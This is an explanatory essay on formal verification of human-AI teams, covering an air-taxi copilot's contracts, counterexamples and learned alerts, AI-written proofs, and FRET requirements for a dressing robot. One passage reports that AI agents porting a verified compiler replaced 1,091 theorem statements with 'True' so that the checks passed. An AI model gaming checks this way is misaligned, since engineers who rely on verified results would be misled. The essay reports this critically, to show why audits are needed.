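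The project team noticed the problem because properties were passing immediately. Engineers can catch such problems more reliably by adding to every batch a property they know is false, such as "the throttle never moves". If it passes, something is wrong with the model, and none of the other results from that batch can be trusted.

### Where the two proofs fail to meet

The two proofs combine only if the properties that nuXmv checked on the program imply the contract that AGREE used in the team proof. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the properties don't imply it. They wrote the program and the team model in parallel, and the two ended up with different interfaces.

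The clearest difference is that the team model has a recommended sensor and the program has nothing that corresponds to it. The contract's rule for changing sensors makes three demands:

- the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable;
- if the pilot agrees and there is a recommendation, the active sensor changes;
- the new active sensor is the recommended one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the matching nuXmv property as requiring that the copilot not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. This covers only the first demand. A program that did nothing after the pilot agreed would satisfy it, and so would one that switched to the worst sensor on board. If the formula uses the ordinary "until" of temporal logic, it also stops restricting the copilot after the first fault on which the pilot agrees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say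 the property captures the intent of the contract but is "not a perfect semantic match".

The translation is difficult partly because AGREE contracts refer back to the previous step, while nuXmv properties mostly refer to later steps. Some statements are easy to convert. "Always, if there was an alert at the previous step, the pilot answers now" becomes "always, if there is an alert now, the pilot answers at the next step". The rule for changing sensors is harder to convert because it copies an earlier value, the sensor recommended one step ago. Engineers can add a variable to store that value, but this doesn't help if the program never had it.

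The researchers noticed that the check on the replacement sensor was missing while matching the contract to nuXmv properties by hand. Line 1 of the hand proof of Property 8 depends on this check, so we should ask how much harm its absence does.

Under the team model's definition, it does none as long as the pilot answers promptly. If GPS is unreliable, lidar and the IMU are either both reliable or both unreliable, because there is never just one reliable sensor. If both are reliable, either is an acceptable replacement. If neither is, Property 8 allows an unreliable sensor to be active.

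A late answer changes this. In an invented example, suppose the program holds on to a suggestion until the pilot responds:

| Step | Sensors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPS is wrong; lidar and the IMU agree | The copilot suggests lidar |
| 4 | GPS has recovered and agrees with the IMU; lidar has drifted | The pilot has not answered yet |
| 6 | As at step 4 | The pilot agrees to the suggestion from step 1, and the copilot switches to lidar |

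Lidar is now active and unreliable. It was already unreliable at step 5, when two reliable sensors were available, and the pilot has not rejected any alert about it, so Property 8 is false. A copilot that checked the replacement again before switching would have avoided this, even with the same slow pilot. The example cannot occur under the team proof's assumption that pilots answer at once, so the weaker program makes the team's safety depend more heavily on that assumption.

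The next table sets out the whole chain from the running program to the nine team properties.

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The contracts imply the team properties | Proof in AGREE |
| The properties checked on the program imply the copilot's contract | The researchers' judgement, with known gaps |
| The translated model has those properties, given the input template | Proof in nuXmv |
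| The Soar program behaves like the translated model | The design of the translator, without a proof |
| The Java program calculates sensor errors and routes correctly | Outside both proofs |
| The aircraft and its sensors behave like the template | Data from a flight simulator |

So there is one proof about an idealised copilot and a set of proofs about a model of the real one, but no end-to-end proof that the real copilot has the nine properties when it flies with a pilot who behaves as assumed.

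Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose to close the gap by having engineers write the team model first, build the program from the interface and requirements in that model, and keep the two consistent as either changes. They also want an algorithm that converts each AGREE requirement into a nuXmv property, so that nobody has to match them by intent. This would remove the second gap in the table, but the algorithm itself would still need to be proved correct.

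### Other translations of cognitive programs

In 2018, some of the same researchers translated a Soar copilot with 15 rules, which handled an engine failure during takeoff, into the language of Uppaal. Uppaal is a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It can therefore express a time limit in seconds, whereas the later nuXmv model counts steps. Each Soar rule became a small automaton, and a scheduler decided when the rules could run.

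That check found an error that simulation had missed. The copilot kept increasing a counter while it waited for new data. In the simulator, something always happened before the counter grew too large, but Uppaal found a run in which nothing happened and the counter went out of range. But the earlier work did not model the team, so it could not connect the program to requirements on a pilot.

An undated poster on the Uppaal work, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge, Carvalho and Davis, lists difficulties with the translation. One is the lack of an operator for a variable's previous value, which caused trouble again in nuXmv. The poster also outlines how to handle a copilot that learns. The copilot would learn new rules offline and use them in operation only after a model checker had verified them.

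Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019), in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, translated programs written in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to simulate how people carry out tasks. They modelled the architecture once, including its memory and its cycle of choosing and running rules, and then translated each program's rules separately, by hand. Readers can therefore inspect the model of the architecture without reading any particular program. The Soar translator instead puts the cycle and the rules in the same generated code.

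Langenfeld and colleagues looked mainly for programming mistakes such as deadlocks, in which no rule can run although the task is unfinished. Checking an addition program with 1,000 rules took about 12 seconds on a laptop, and checking a published model of human spatial reasoning with about 40 rules took 0.146 seconds and found no deadlocks. These results assume perfect memory, because the translation leaves out ACT-R's account of forgetting. A deadlock found under that assumption is a real error, but a program that passes could still get stuck when its simulated person forgets something.

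A later paper, *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R*, gives a separate mathematical definition of ACT-R and shows how to use it to prove the timed-automata version correct. The Soar translator has no such proof.

Progress towards a general translator has been slow. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues tried to cover both Soar and ACT-R through a common description of how cognitive architectures work. They wrote three small programs in each: one decides whether to eat or drink, one recalls facts, and one measures out water with two jugs. They then translated the programs into nuXmv's language by hand, leaving out learning and random variation in memory. The abstract says the method enables automated analysis, but according to the paper they ran no automated verification. They found the manual work tedious and error-prone and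 plan to write a compiler. The air-taxi project's automatic translator, with 50 completed queries, is therefore still more advanced.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write the kind of proof that is missing for the translator. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to prove that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Human experts had earlier spent several months on the proof for a closely related step. Claude Code wrote the whole proof, about 7,800 lines, in about 96 hours, with human guidance and the older proof as a template. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the result.

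For the copilot, the corresponding theorem would be that the nuXmv model can do everything the Soar program can do. Any property that holds for every behaviour of the model would then hold for the program. Someone would first need to define Soar's cycle mathematically, as others have done for ACT-R. The first attempt at a proof would probably fail because the translator has only two levels of priority, and that failure would be useful to know about. Paraskevopoulou's theorem also covers only programs that finish, whereas a copilot's cycle repeats throughout the flight, so the copilot's theorem would have to cover programs that keep running.

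Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) reported larger results in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They gave an AI agent all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. The agent proved every one in about 380 hours of computing time, then proved another 217 about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. In each case the researchers removed the human proof and kept the statement, so the agent always had the exact statement to prove. They still had to check that it had not dropped or weakened a lemma.

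Mistakes now tend to slip through in the wording of the statements. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to another proof assistant, Lean, in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI agents. The first audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True". Lean had accepted the files because "True" is a valid theorem. As with the copilot's air brake, the software reported success on statements that had lost their content.

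*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty on 500 real software problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of them without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually restricted only part of the required behaviour.

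The copilot's sensor property has this fault because it restricts when the copilot may change sensors but not which sensor it changes to. AI has made proving a property much less work once someone has stated it correctly, so a project like this one could now prove the full contract on the program instead of an approximation. Ma and colleagues also use a test that would help with the wording. They make small deliberate errors in a correct program and check that the proof then fails. An engineer could alter the copilot so that it switches to the wrong sensor after the pilot agrees, and run nuXmv again. The property would still pass, which would show the engineer that it was too weak.

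## The same copilot when the pilot does not answer, and when it learns

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left two questions for future work: what happens when a busy pilot doesn't answer an alert, and how to verify a copilot that learns. Ganeriwala and colleagues took up both in their later version of the air-taxi copilot.

### Adding faults to a contract model

The team proof assumes that every component meets its contract. To see what happens when one doesn't, the project used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets engineers add faults to a model. Stewart, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering*, illustrate AMASE with an aircraft's wheel brakes. A sensor reads the position of the brake pedal and sends it to a computer, and the sensor's contract is that the signal matches the pedal's position. An analyst separately defines a fault, such as the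 output being stuck at zero. The faulty value replaces the sensor's normal output only while the fault is active.

The other contracts determine what happens next, so the analyst does not have to describe it. The brake computer receives a zero and correctly responds as if nobody were pressing the pedal. The valve therefore applies no pressure, and the property "if the pilot presses the pedal, there is brake pressure" fails, although only the sensor is faulty. An older method for AADL models requires engineers to write out by hand how each error passes through each component, which Stewart and colleagues warn can lead to mistakes.

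The analyst also limits which faults can occur together by setting a maximum number of faults or a minimum probability for the combination. Within that limit, the tool searches for a counterexample and can list every minimal combination of faults that violates a property.

A probabilistic analysis requires a probability for each fault. In the brake example, the pedal sensor inverts its signal with a probability of 5 in a million. Engineers normally take such figures from hardware specification sheets, but no such sheet exists for a pilot. Pilots are also more likely to miss an alert when something else has already gone wrong, so an analyst who treated the two events as independent would underestimate how often they happen together. Ganeriwala and colleagues give no probability that the pilot will fail to respond and ask only whether a missing response can violate a team property.

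### The two-step counterexample

In their model, the silent-pilot fault replaces the pilot's answer with Neutral at a step where the contract requires Agree or Disagree. Two team properties fail when this fault is switched on.

One property that fails is that the pilot responds to alerts. This failure is trivial because the fault is defined as a pilot who does not respond. The other is Property 8, which allows an unreliable sensor to be active only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step. AMASE found a two-step violation. Levels 1 and 2 in the table are bands of moderate error.

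| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | GPS | GPS |
| Size of the GPS error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Copilot's assessment of GPS | unreliable | unreliable |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | GPS (set by convention) | lidar |
| Pilot's answer | none | none |
| Silent-pilot fault | inactive | active |
| Property 8 | holds | fails |

At step 0 the alert has just appeared, so the pilot is not yet required to answer. GPS counts as having just become unreliable, so Property 8 holds. The copilot recommends lidar.

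At step 1 the pilot is due to answer but does not. The copilot may change sensors only if the pilot agrees, so GPS stays active while its error grows. None of the three permitted explanations applies: the pilot did not disagree, GPS was already unreliable at step 0, and a reliable sensor was available then. This counterexample is as short as possible, because Property 8 always holds at step 0.

The copilot had detected the problem and found a replacement, but the rules did not let it switch without an answer from the pilot. Line 4 of the hand proof of Property 8 relied on the pilot's guarantee and is now false.

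A pilot who answers one step late violates Property 8 just as an unconscious pilot does, so the counterexample does not show how serious the problem is. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis lists a delayed response among the faults the project analysed with AMASE. The engineers would have to add a time limit to the property to separate a harmless delay from a dangerous one.

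### Switching after five seconds

Ganeriwala and colleagues also describe a copilot that switches to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not respond within 5 seconds, provided that the error is "within a safety threshold". Such a rule is reasonable because, as Neogi and colleagues argue, a safety analysis may not be able to rely on the pilot to handle a failure if the pilot lacks the time, situational awareness or practised skill to respond.

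In "if O and E and M hold, then T holds", the switch moves part of O, the operator assumption, into M, the machine's guarantees. To use this in a proof, we could add a rule to the copilot's contract: if the pilot has left an alert about the active sensor unanswered for five steps in a row, the recommended sensor becomes active. This assumes that each step lasts one second and ignores, for now, the condition on the size of the error. Property 8 also needs a fourth permitted explanation, that the pilot has been silent for fewer than five steps.

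Now suppose that GPS is active and unreliable and that none of the three original explanations applies.

1. As in the original proof, the pilot's answer now is not Agree, because the copilot would then have switched to the other sensor it had recommended.
2. It is not Disagree either, because that is one of the explanations ruled out.
3. The pilot is therefore silent. If this were the fifth silent step in a row, the copilot would have switched, so the silence has lasted for fewer than five steps.

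The proof never uses the pilot's guarantee, so the revised property would hold even if the pilot never responded. The property is weaker than before because it allows up to five seconds on a bad sensor, and the engineers would have to show that the aircraft can fly safely for that long.

The design still depends on the pilot to reject a wrong alert in time. If the pilot doesn't answer within 5 seconds, the system now switches sensors, whereas under the old rule it kept the current one. In the earlier example, where lidar and the IMU share a wrong reference point and GPS is right, a pilot who took 8 seconds to look out of the window and compare landmarks would find that the aircraft had already switched to the wrong position. Ganeriwala and colleagues don't explain why they chose 5 seconds, and they report no test of whether pilots can judge an alert in that time.

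The copilot's new authority calls for requirements that the old design could do without:

- *Checking the replacement.* The copilot must confirm that the new sensor is reliable at the moment it switches. The original program lacked this check, which did little harm as long as pilots answered promptly. The automatic switch happens only when they haven't.
- *Late answers.* Someone must decide what happens if the pilot rejects the alert after 6 seconds. Ganeriwala and colleagues say that the pilot keeps ultimate authority, so a late rejection should presumably bring GPS back.
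- *Brief recoveries.* A GPS signal among tall buildings may fail for four seconds, recover for one and fail again. If each recovery restarts the count, the copilot never switches, and the revised property holds throughout.

The pilot also needs to know that the copilot has switched sensors. Neogi and colleagues describe a general problem in teams where one member has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible member has to monitor the other, which is extra work. In a computer model of drone deliveries, researchers at Pennsylvania State University found that as workload rose, monitoring happened too late to help. A pilot who is too busy to answer an alert may well be too busy to notice the switch.

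The condition on the size of the error is unclear. "Within a safety threshold" could mean that the error is small enough for the copilot to deal with alone, or that it is in the range the design calls Safety, which contains the largest errors. The paper uses nearly the same phrase in the second sense when it describes alerts. On the first reading, the copilot leaves the worst errors to a pilot who isn't answering. On the second, it would do nothing in the counterexample above, where the error reaches only level 2. Either way, Property 8 would need a further exception. The engineers would have had to choose one reading if they had written the rule as a contract.

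Stewart and colleagues recommend updating the model after a design change and repeating the analysis. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not report doing this for the automatic switch, and they give no contract for it. Their evidence comes from X-Plane simulations in which the copilot switched sensors by itself without any pilot input. The earlier team proof does not cover this design, because it relies on the rule that the active sensor changes only if the pilot agrees, and the automatic switch breaks that rule.

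### Learning when to warn

The other extension lets the copilot learn how early a particular pilot wants to hear about a sensor error. Ganeriwala and colleagues divide error sizes into four ranges.

| Range of error | Does the copilot warn the pilot? |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never |
| Level 1 | Depends on what it has learned for this sensor |
| Level 2 | Depends on what it has learned for this sensor |
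| Safety | Always |

The copilot learns through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to rewards. For each sensor, it has one score for warning and another for not warning in each of the two middle ranges, and it tends to choose the option with the higher score. The score for warning goes up when the pilot accepts an alert and down when the pilot rejects it. A bar on the display is red where the copilot will warn and green where it won't, so the pilot can see what it has learned.

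The researchers trained the copilot with a scripted pilot, a short program that answers according to fixed preferences. Each training trial introduced a random sensor error, and the copilot decided whether to warn. It received +1 if its decision matched the script and −1 if it didn't. The script called for a warning whenever the error was 9 or more, where level 2 begins. In the test trials, the error grew steadily until it reached the safety threshold.

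Neogi and colleagues report 50 trials. After about 35, the score of the rule for warning settled near 1.70 and that of the rule for not warning near −1.60. The researchers had no principled way to decide when to end training, so they watched the scores until the changes became small. Neogi and colleagues call this decision "more an art than a science". Different starting values can also lead to different final thresholds.

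A settled score does not mean that the copilot always makes the same choice. One of the selection methods the researchers tried, the Boltzmann method, sometimes picks the option with the lower score in order to explore. The odds in favour of the better option are

**e^(difference between the scores ÷ temperature)**

where the temperature is a number that controls how much the program explores. If the two scores above belonged to the same decision, the difference would be 3.30. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of warning would be about 27 to 1, so the copilot would fail to warn about once in 28 times. At a temperature of 0.25, it would fail to warn about once in 540,000 times. (Both temperatures are chosen for illustration.) Someone who wants to prove that the copilot warns at level 2 therefore has to know whether it is still exploring.

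Neogi and colleagues report fewer false alarms when the copilot could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight. It was also important that learning about one sensor did not change what the copilot had learned about another.

It is harder to tell whether the copilot learned what its pilot wanted. Ganeriwala and colleagues list preferences for each sensor that do not match the rule about errors of 9 or more. For GPS, the listed pilot wants a warning about the smaller error (level 1) but not the larger one (level 2). The same pilot wants warnings at both levels for lidar and at neither for the IMU. Yet the learned scores that the paper quotes for warning at low error are −1.00 for lidar and 0.95 for the IMU, the reverse of the listed preferences. These numbers may come from different runs, though the paper doesn't say so, and they make it difficult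 to check the paper's conclusion that the copilot adapted to the pilot's preferences.

### What the proof of the learning copilot covers

Davis, who led the project at Collins Aerospace, writes that after the team added learning to the copilot, "each of the requirements was proved of the resulting system". Neogi and colleagues repeat this almost word for word and cite a 2023 conference paper by members of the project. Neither account specifies the requirements or states whether the proof covers a copilot that is still learning.

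Engineers could train the copilot, freeze its scores and prove properties of the result. The proof would cover a single policy, meaning a fixed set of choices about when to warn, and would no longer apply once a new answer from the pilot changed a score enough to alter a choice. They could instead include the learning algorithm in the model, so that the scores change as the model runs. That would cover learning in progress, but the model checker would have to account for every possible history of rewards.

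A simpler approach is to assume nothing about the learned choices. The copilot uses its scores only in the two middle ranges, so they cannot affect the requirement "always, if the error is in the Safety range, the copilot warns the pilot". Three sensors and two middle ranges give six learned choices, and so 2⁶ = 64 possible finished policies, and the requirement holds for all of them. It also holds if the copilot switches policies during a flight, or if its training went badly. The same argument shows that the copilot never warns in the Normal range.

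Ganeriwala and colleagues state that the team model does not represent the learning algorithm or how the pilot's answers affect later alerts. The copilot's contract fixes its assessment of a sensor in the Normal and Safety ranges, and AGREE must consider every behaviour the contract permits. Any team property that AGREE proves from this contract therefore holds before, during and after training, as long as the copilot satisfies the contract.

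Because such a proof holds for bad policies as well as good ones, it cannot show that the copilot has learned anything useful. It can also cover less than it seems to, because Property 8 restricts only the use of sensors that the copilot has assessed as unreliable. If a pilot teaches the copilot not to warn about GPS errors at level 2, and the copilot then treats GPS as reliable at that level, Property 8 no longer restricts its use there and remains true while the aircraft flies with a larger error than before. How large the error can get without an alert depends on the Safety threshold that the engineers set. If they set it too high for flying between buildings, the proof will still succeed.

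The fixed limits also have to exist in the actual program. A proof about the Soar code would need to show that no learned rule can override the rule that always warns in the Safety range. In their paper on the common model of cognition, Ganeriwala and colleagues mention a separate 2025 article in which they automatically translated a Soar program, including its reinforcement learning components, into nuXmv. They do not explain in their summary whether the scores in the translated model change as it runs.

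The experiments seem to have used a finished policy, since the researchers trained the copilot first and tested it afterwards. But the design they describe is a continuous loop in which each answer from the pilot refines the next alert. The accounts of Davis and of Neogi and colleagues do not establish a proof of that loop. The published model does support a guarantee about the two outer ranges if the program implements them as fixed rules.

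### What a scripted pilot leaves out

A scripted pilot is a good test of whether a learning algorithm works at all. It gives consistent answers, never gets tired and can go through 50 sensor errors in a row. But the script encodes the engineers' assumption about the pilot, so testing with it cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong.

The script also gave the copilot information that a real pilot would not, because it scored every decision, including decisions not to warn. In the design for real flights, the reward comes from the pilot's answer to an alert, so a decision not to warn gets no score. If a pilot rejects a few level 2 warnings and the copilot stops giving them, it cannot detect that the pilot has changed their mind unless it occasionally warns again as an experiment. The red and green bar helps here, but only if the pilot looks at it.

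Real answers are also harder to interpret. Pressing Disagree might mean that the GPS is working properly, that the error is real but too small to matter, or that the pilot is in the middle of a landing and wants the message to go away. The copilot treats all three as a reason to warn less often. The same button also determines which sensor the aircraft uses, so a pilot who rejects one false alarm makes later alerts less likely, including correct ones. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not say what the copilot should learn when the pilot does not answer, although they built the automatic switch for that case.

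A script can also supply 35 trials in moments, whereas a real pilot would have to experience that many moderate sensor errors, and more if the copilot learns separately for each sensor and phase of flight. The copilot would probably do most of its learning in a simulator or from other pilots. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learned component may stop meeting its specification when its users have different thresholds for alerts, and Ganeriwala and colleagues leave adapting to different pilots for future work. Until that work is done, a pilot who takes over the aircraft from a colleague could inherit a copilot that has learned not to report errors the new pilot would want to know about.

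## A robot that helps people dress: from hazards to formal requirements

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hazards of a robot that helps people put on clothes. The air-taxi team took its requirements from two scenarios and from crew resource management, without a systematic search for hazards. The dressing robot identifies a garment, prepares it, approaches the person, guides an arm into the sleeve and finishes the task.

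Daniel Delgado Bellamy and colleagues analysed the hazards of this robot in 2021. They listed mistakes the person might make, either at a particular stage or at any time. For the robot, they used five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to consider how each of its actions could go wrong. Hazel Taylor and colleagues then wrote 146 requirements in ordinary English, and Chakraborty and colleagues formalised all of them.

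### The parts of a FRET sentence

They used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET turns it into a formula in temporal logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the parts of a sentence:

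| Part | What it states | Example from the dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode of operation in which the requirement applies | in detectionMode |
| Condition | What triggers the response | when potentialCollisionDetected |
| Component | Who or what must comply | Robot |
| "shall" | That this is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | with probability ≥ 0.9 |
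| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy trajectoryPaused |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. If the writer leaves out the scope, the requirement applies all the time, and if they leave out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". Four of the dressing requirements have no timing and three more specify "eventually", so a very slow robot could satisfy any of these seven.

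### From a hazard to a formula

One entry in the hazard analysis is "User obstructs path". It recommends that the robot track the person's position, alert them at a set boundary "and/or" have an emergency stop. An engineer could read "and/or" as permission to build only one of these. Chakraborty and colleagues split the entry into three requirements, so the robot needs them all. We can follow one of the three to its formula:

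1. *Hazard.* The person is in the robot's path.
2. *English.* The robot responds to a potential collision by pausing and reminding the person to remain still.
3. *FRETISH.* When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued.
4. *Temporal logic.* Write *p* for "the robot has detected a potential collision" and *q* for "the robot has paused and given the reminder". The formula is

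**G((¬p ∧ X p) → X q) ∧ (p → q)**

G means "always", X means "next", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first half requires *q* at every step where *p* changes from false to true. The second half covers the case where *p* is already true at the start. FRET selects the formula based on the scope, the kind of condition and the timing. This sentence therefore gets the same pattern as the requirement that the robot stop when it loses track of the person, for which Chakraborty and colleagues print the formula.

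The formula is weaker than the English suggests, as this sequence shows:

| Step | Potential collision detected | Robot | Why the formula allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | moving | nothing has triggered the requirement |
| 1 | yes | paused, gives the reminder | this is the required response |
| 2 | yes | moving again | *p* has not just become true |

The robot may start moving again while the person is still in the way, unless another requirement keeps it paused. This is because "when" in FRET means "at the moment this becomes true". "Whenever" means "at every step where this is true", so it would keep the robot still, but it would also make the robot repeat its reminder at every step. The engineer would do better to write two sentences, using "whenever" for the pause and "when" for the reminder.

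In the formula, "immediately" means "at the same step", and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that a physical robot reacts without delay. An arm takes time to brake, so a step has to be long enough to include the braking, and someone has to check that the arm can't hurt anyone in that time.

### What the translation changed, and what resisted it

Chakraborty and colleagues translated all 146 requirements into FRETISH, but some came out identical, leaving 117 different sentences. The sentence about pausing, for example, also covers a separate entry about a person who moves while close to the robot. The researchers recorded every hazard behind each sentence so that nobody would later delete a sentence after dealing with only one of its hazards.

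"Immediately" appears in 44 of the 117 sentences and "before" in 38. Sentences with "before" put events in order, such as one requiring that the robot has dressed the person correctly before it treats the task as complete. Only 10 sentences use "within" to set a time limit.

Vague words caused the most obvious difficulty. One requirement asks for corrective action "in a timely manner", which FRET cannot express. The researchers chose 30 seconds after consulting an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. In another requirement, "timely" became 5 ticks (steps of the model) and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. These numbers make the requirements testable, but they rest on one expert's experience, and a 30-second wait could be harmless or very painful depending on what the robot needs to correct.

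The formal requirements omit some distinctions made in the English ones. One English requirement is that the robot listen for the person's voice while giving spoken feedback. Another is that it stop talking when the person speaks. Both became the same formal requirement: if the robot detects speech during its feedback, the feedback stops. A robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy this vacuously, because it never detects any speech. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version loses the duty to listen.

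FRET also cannot state relationships between certain words. The English requirements use the words "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" for data, and the expert explained that data must be valid and accurate to be correct. In FRET these are separate labels, so a model could treat a position as correct but not valid, and FRET would not flag the contradiction.

### Requirements with probabilities

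Mavridou and colleagues recently added the probability field. For sentences that use it, FRET produces formulas in PCTL*, a temporal logic that can also express probabilities. The field and the new "whenever" condition together raised the number of sentence patterns from 160 to 560. The researchers tried the field on 334 requirements from published research and industry. To check the translations, they generated random models and compared each formula's result with the expected answer from a separate program.

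Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after the condition, so that a robot that never detects a potential collision fails the requirement: "whenever there is a potential collision, the robot shall with probability at least 0.9 detect it". Such a robot could pass if the probability came first, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot detects every potential collision in a session". Suppose a potential collision arises in 5 of every 100 dressing sessions. The robot would meet this second requirement without detecting anything, because the other 95 sessions contain no potential collision.

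Ten of the dressing requirements contain a probability, and one of them is about detecting potential collisions. FRET turned it into

**P≥1[G(potential collision → P≥0.9[detected])]**

The inner P is the probability, starting from the current step, that what follows in the brackets comes true. Because the sentence uses "immediately", the brackets contain only a fact about the current step, namely whether the robot has detected the collision. The probability is therefore 1 or 0, and only 1 is at least 0.9. So the formula requires the robot to detect every potential collision, and it would mean the same with 0.5 in place of 0.9. Mavridou and colleagues describe this effect when they explain why they did not put the probability directly before the response, but using "immediately" reintroduces it. With "at the next timepoint", the outcome would still be uncertain, and the 0.9 would matter.

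Even with the intended meaning, the robot could miss one potential collision in ten. The requirement to pause would not help in those cases, because it applies only "when potentialCollisionDetected".

### Checking whether any robot could comply

Chakraborty and colleagues then used FRET to check whether the requirements were realisable. They had sorted the requirements into six categories, such as safety and communication, and checked each one separately. In the safety category, the solver crashed on one group of related requirements, timed out on two groups and found four groups that nobody could implement.

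Most of the failures, in four of the six categories, concerned the first step. For example, one requirement is that the task is not complete until the robot has dressed the person correctly. If the model allows "complete" to be true at the first step, before the robot has done anything, it violates this requirement. The remedy is to add an assumption about how a session starts, which Chakraborty and colleagues leave for future work.

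The check also found a conflict among three requirements. One required the robot to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. The other two required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming a command if speech is incomplete or there is too much background noise. When a command is both incomplete and ambiguous, the robot would have to confirm it immediately and also wait to confirm it.

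The proposed repair rewrites the rule on ambiguous commands so that the robot must use several means of communication before confirming. The new wording removes the clash, but it also removes the duty to confirm, so a robot that ignored every ambiguous command would comply. Chakraborty and colleagues reran the check but do not report the result.

The check ignores probabilities, treating "with probability above 0.9" as "always", so it may report conflicts that disappear when the probabilities are taken into account. It also covers only one category of requirements at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

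### The person being dressed

Unlike the air-taxi pilot, the dressing robot's user has no comparable contract. In every example requirement that Chakraborty and colleagues print, the component is the robot. The person appears in the condition, as someone who moves or speaks, or in the response, as someone the robot informs. For instance, when the robot can't move a garment, it must pause, notify the person and ask for input before it continues, but none of the examples requires the person to reply.

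A requirement on the robot alone holds even if the person ignores every reminder. This suits dressing assistance because someone who needs help with dressing may be frail, confused or in pain, and the hazard analysis started from mistakes that people make.

It also limits what anyone can prove. We can conclude from the requirement to pause that the robot stops, but not that the person is unhurt, because a person who keeps moving can still hit a stationary arm. Proving that the person is unhurt would require an assumption about how fast and how far people move. Engineers could write this assumption in FRET, since the component is just a name and could be "User" instead of "Robot". They would then need evidence that users behave that way, just as the air-taxi team needs evidence about its pilots.

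Only one of the 146 requirements is in the category for monitoring how well the team is working, which includes the person's workload. The list therefore has many more requirements for how the robot should respond to events than for noticing that the person is struggling.

### Requirements drafted by language models

The formalisation took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this kind of work, using nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each plain-English requirement together with the program, rewrote the requirement more precisely, and turned it into checks in the program's code. A model checker then looked for a way to make the checks fail.

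The method reached the right verdict for 46.5% of the requirements. NASA's existing tools, which need people to translate the requirements into FRETISH and match their terms to program variables, did about as well but raised more false alarms. The low figure is partly due to a hard benchmark, in which 29 requirements remained undecided, mostly because the calculations were too complex. The language model could also express things that FRETISH can't, such as counting events, by adding variables to the code. Its typical error was to misread a requirement and produce a valid check of a different property.

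That model is now about two years old, and newer ones write far better code. But Claude Opus 4.8's results on *SWE-Proof*, described earlier, suggest that stating requirements correctly is still difficult. That test used ordinary software problems, where much of the intended behaviour is visible in the code. For the dressing robot, a model would need information that is not in the text of the requirement, such as how long a person can comfortably wait with one arm in a sleeve.

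The model could draft sentences in FRETISH, and FRET could then produce the formulas. Mavridou and colleagues discuss structured language as this kind of intermediate step. A dressing expert can read a FRETISH sentence and object to "30 seconds", but would probably not notice an error in the formula. The expert would still need to know some of FRET's conventions, such as the difference between "when" and "whenever".

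### Hazards without a fault

None of this work protects against a hazard that is missing from the list. The analysis of the dressing robot covered ways the robot might deviate from what it should do and ways the person might make a mistake. But when two partners share control, their combined actions can cause harm even if each behaves reasonably.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method designed to find such cases. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), which uses language models to help analysts with the work, sets out its four steps:

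1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

A command can be unsafe because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. These four cases resemble the guide words from the robot's hazard analysis. The bigger difference from that analysis is that people appear in the diagram as controllers, and the analyst has to explain why a sensible controller would give a bad command.

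Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give an example from earlier work on one operator supervising several drones. The software proposes a plan and the operator approves it. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. In the scenario that leads to this, the software updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. The operator is careful and the software keeps its plan up to date, so a search for faults in either could easily miss the problem.

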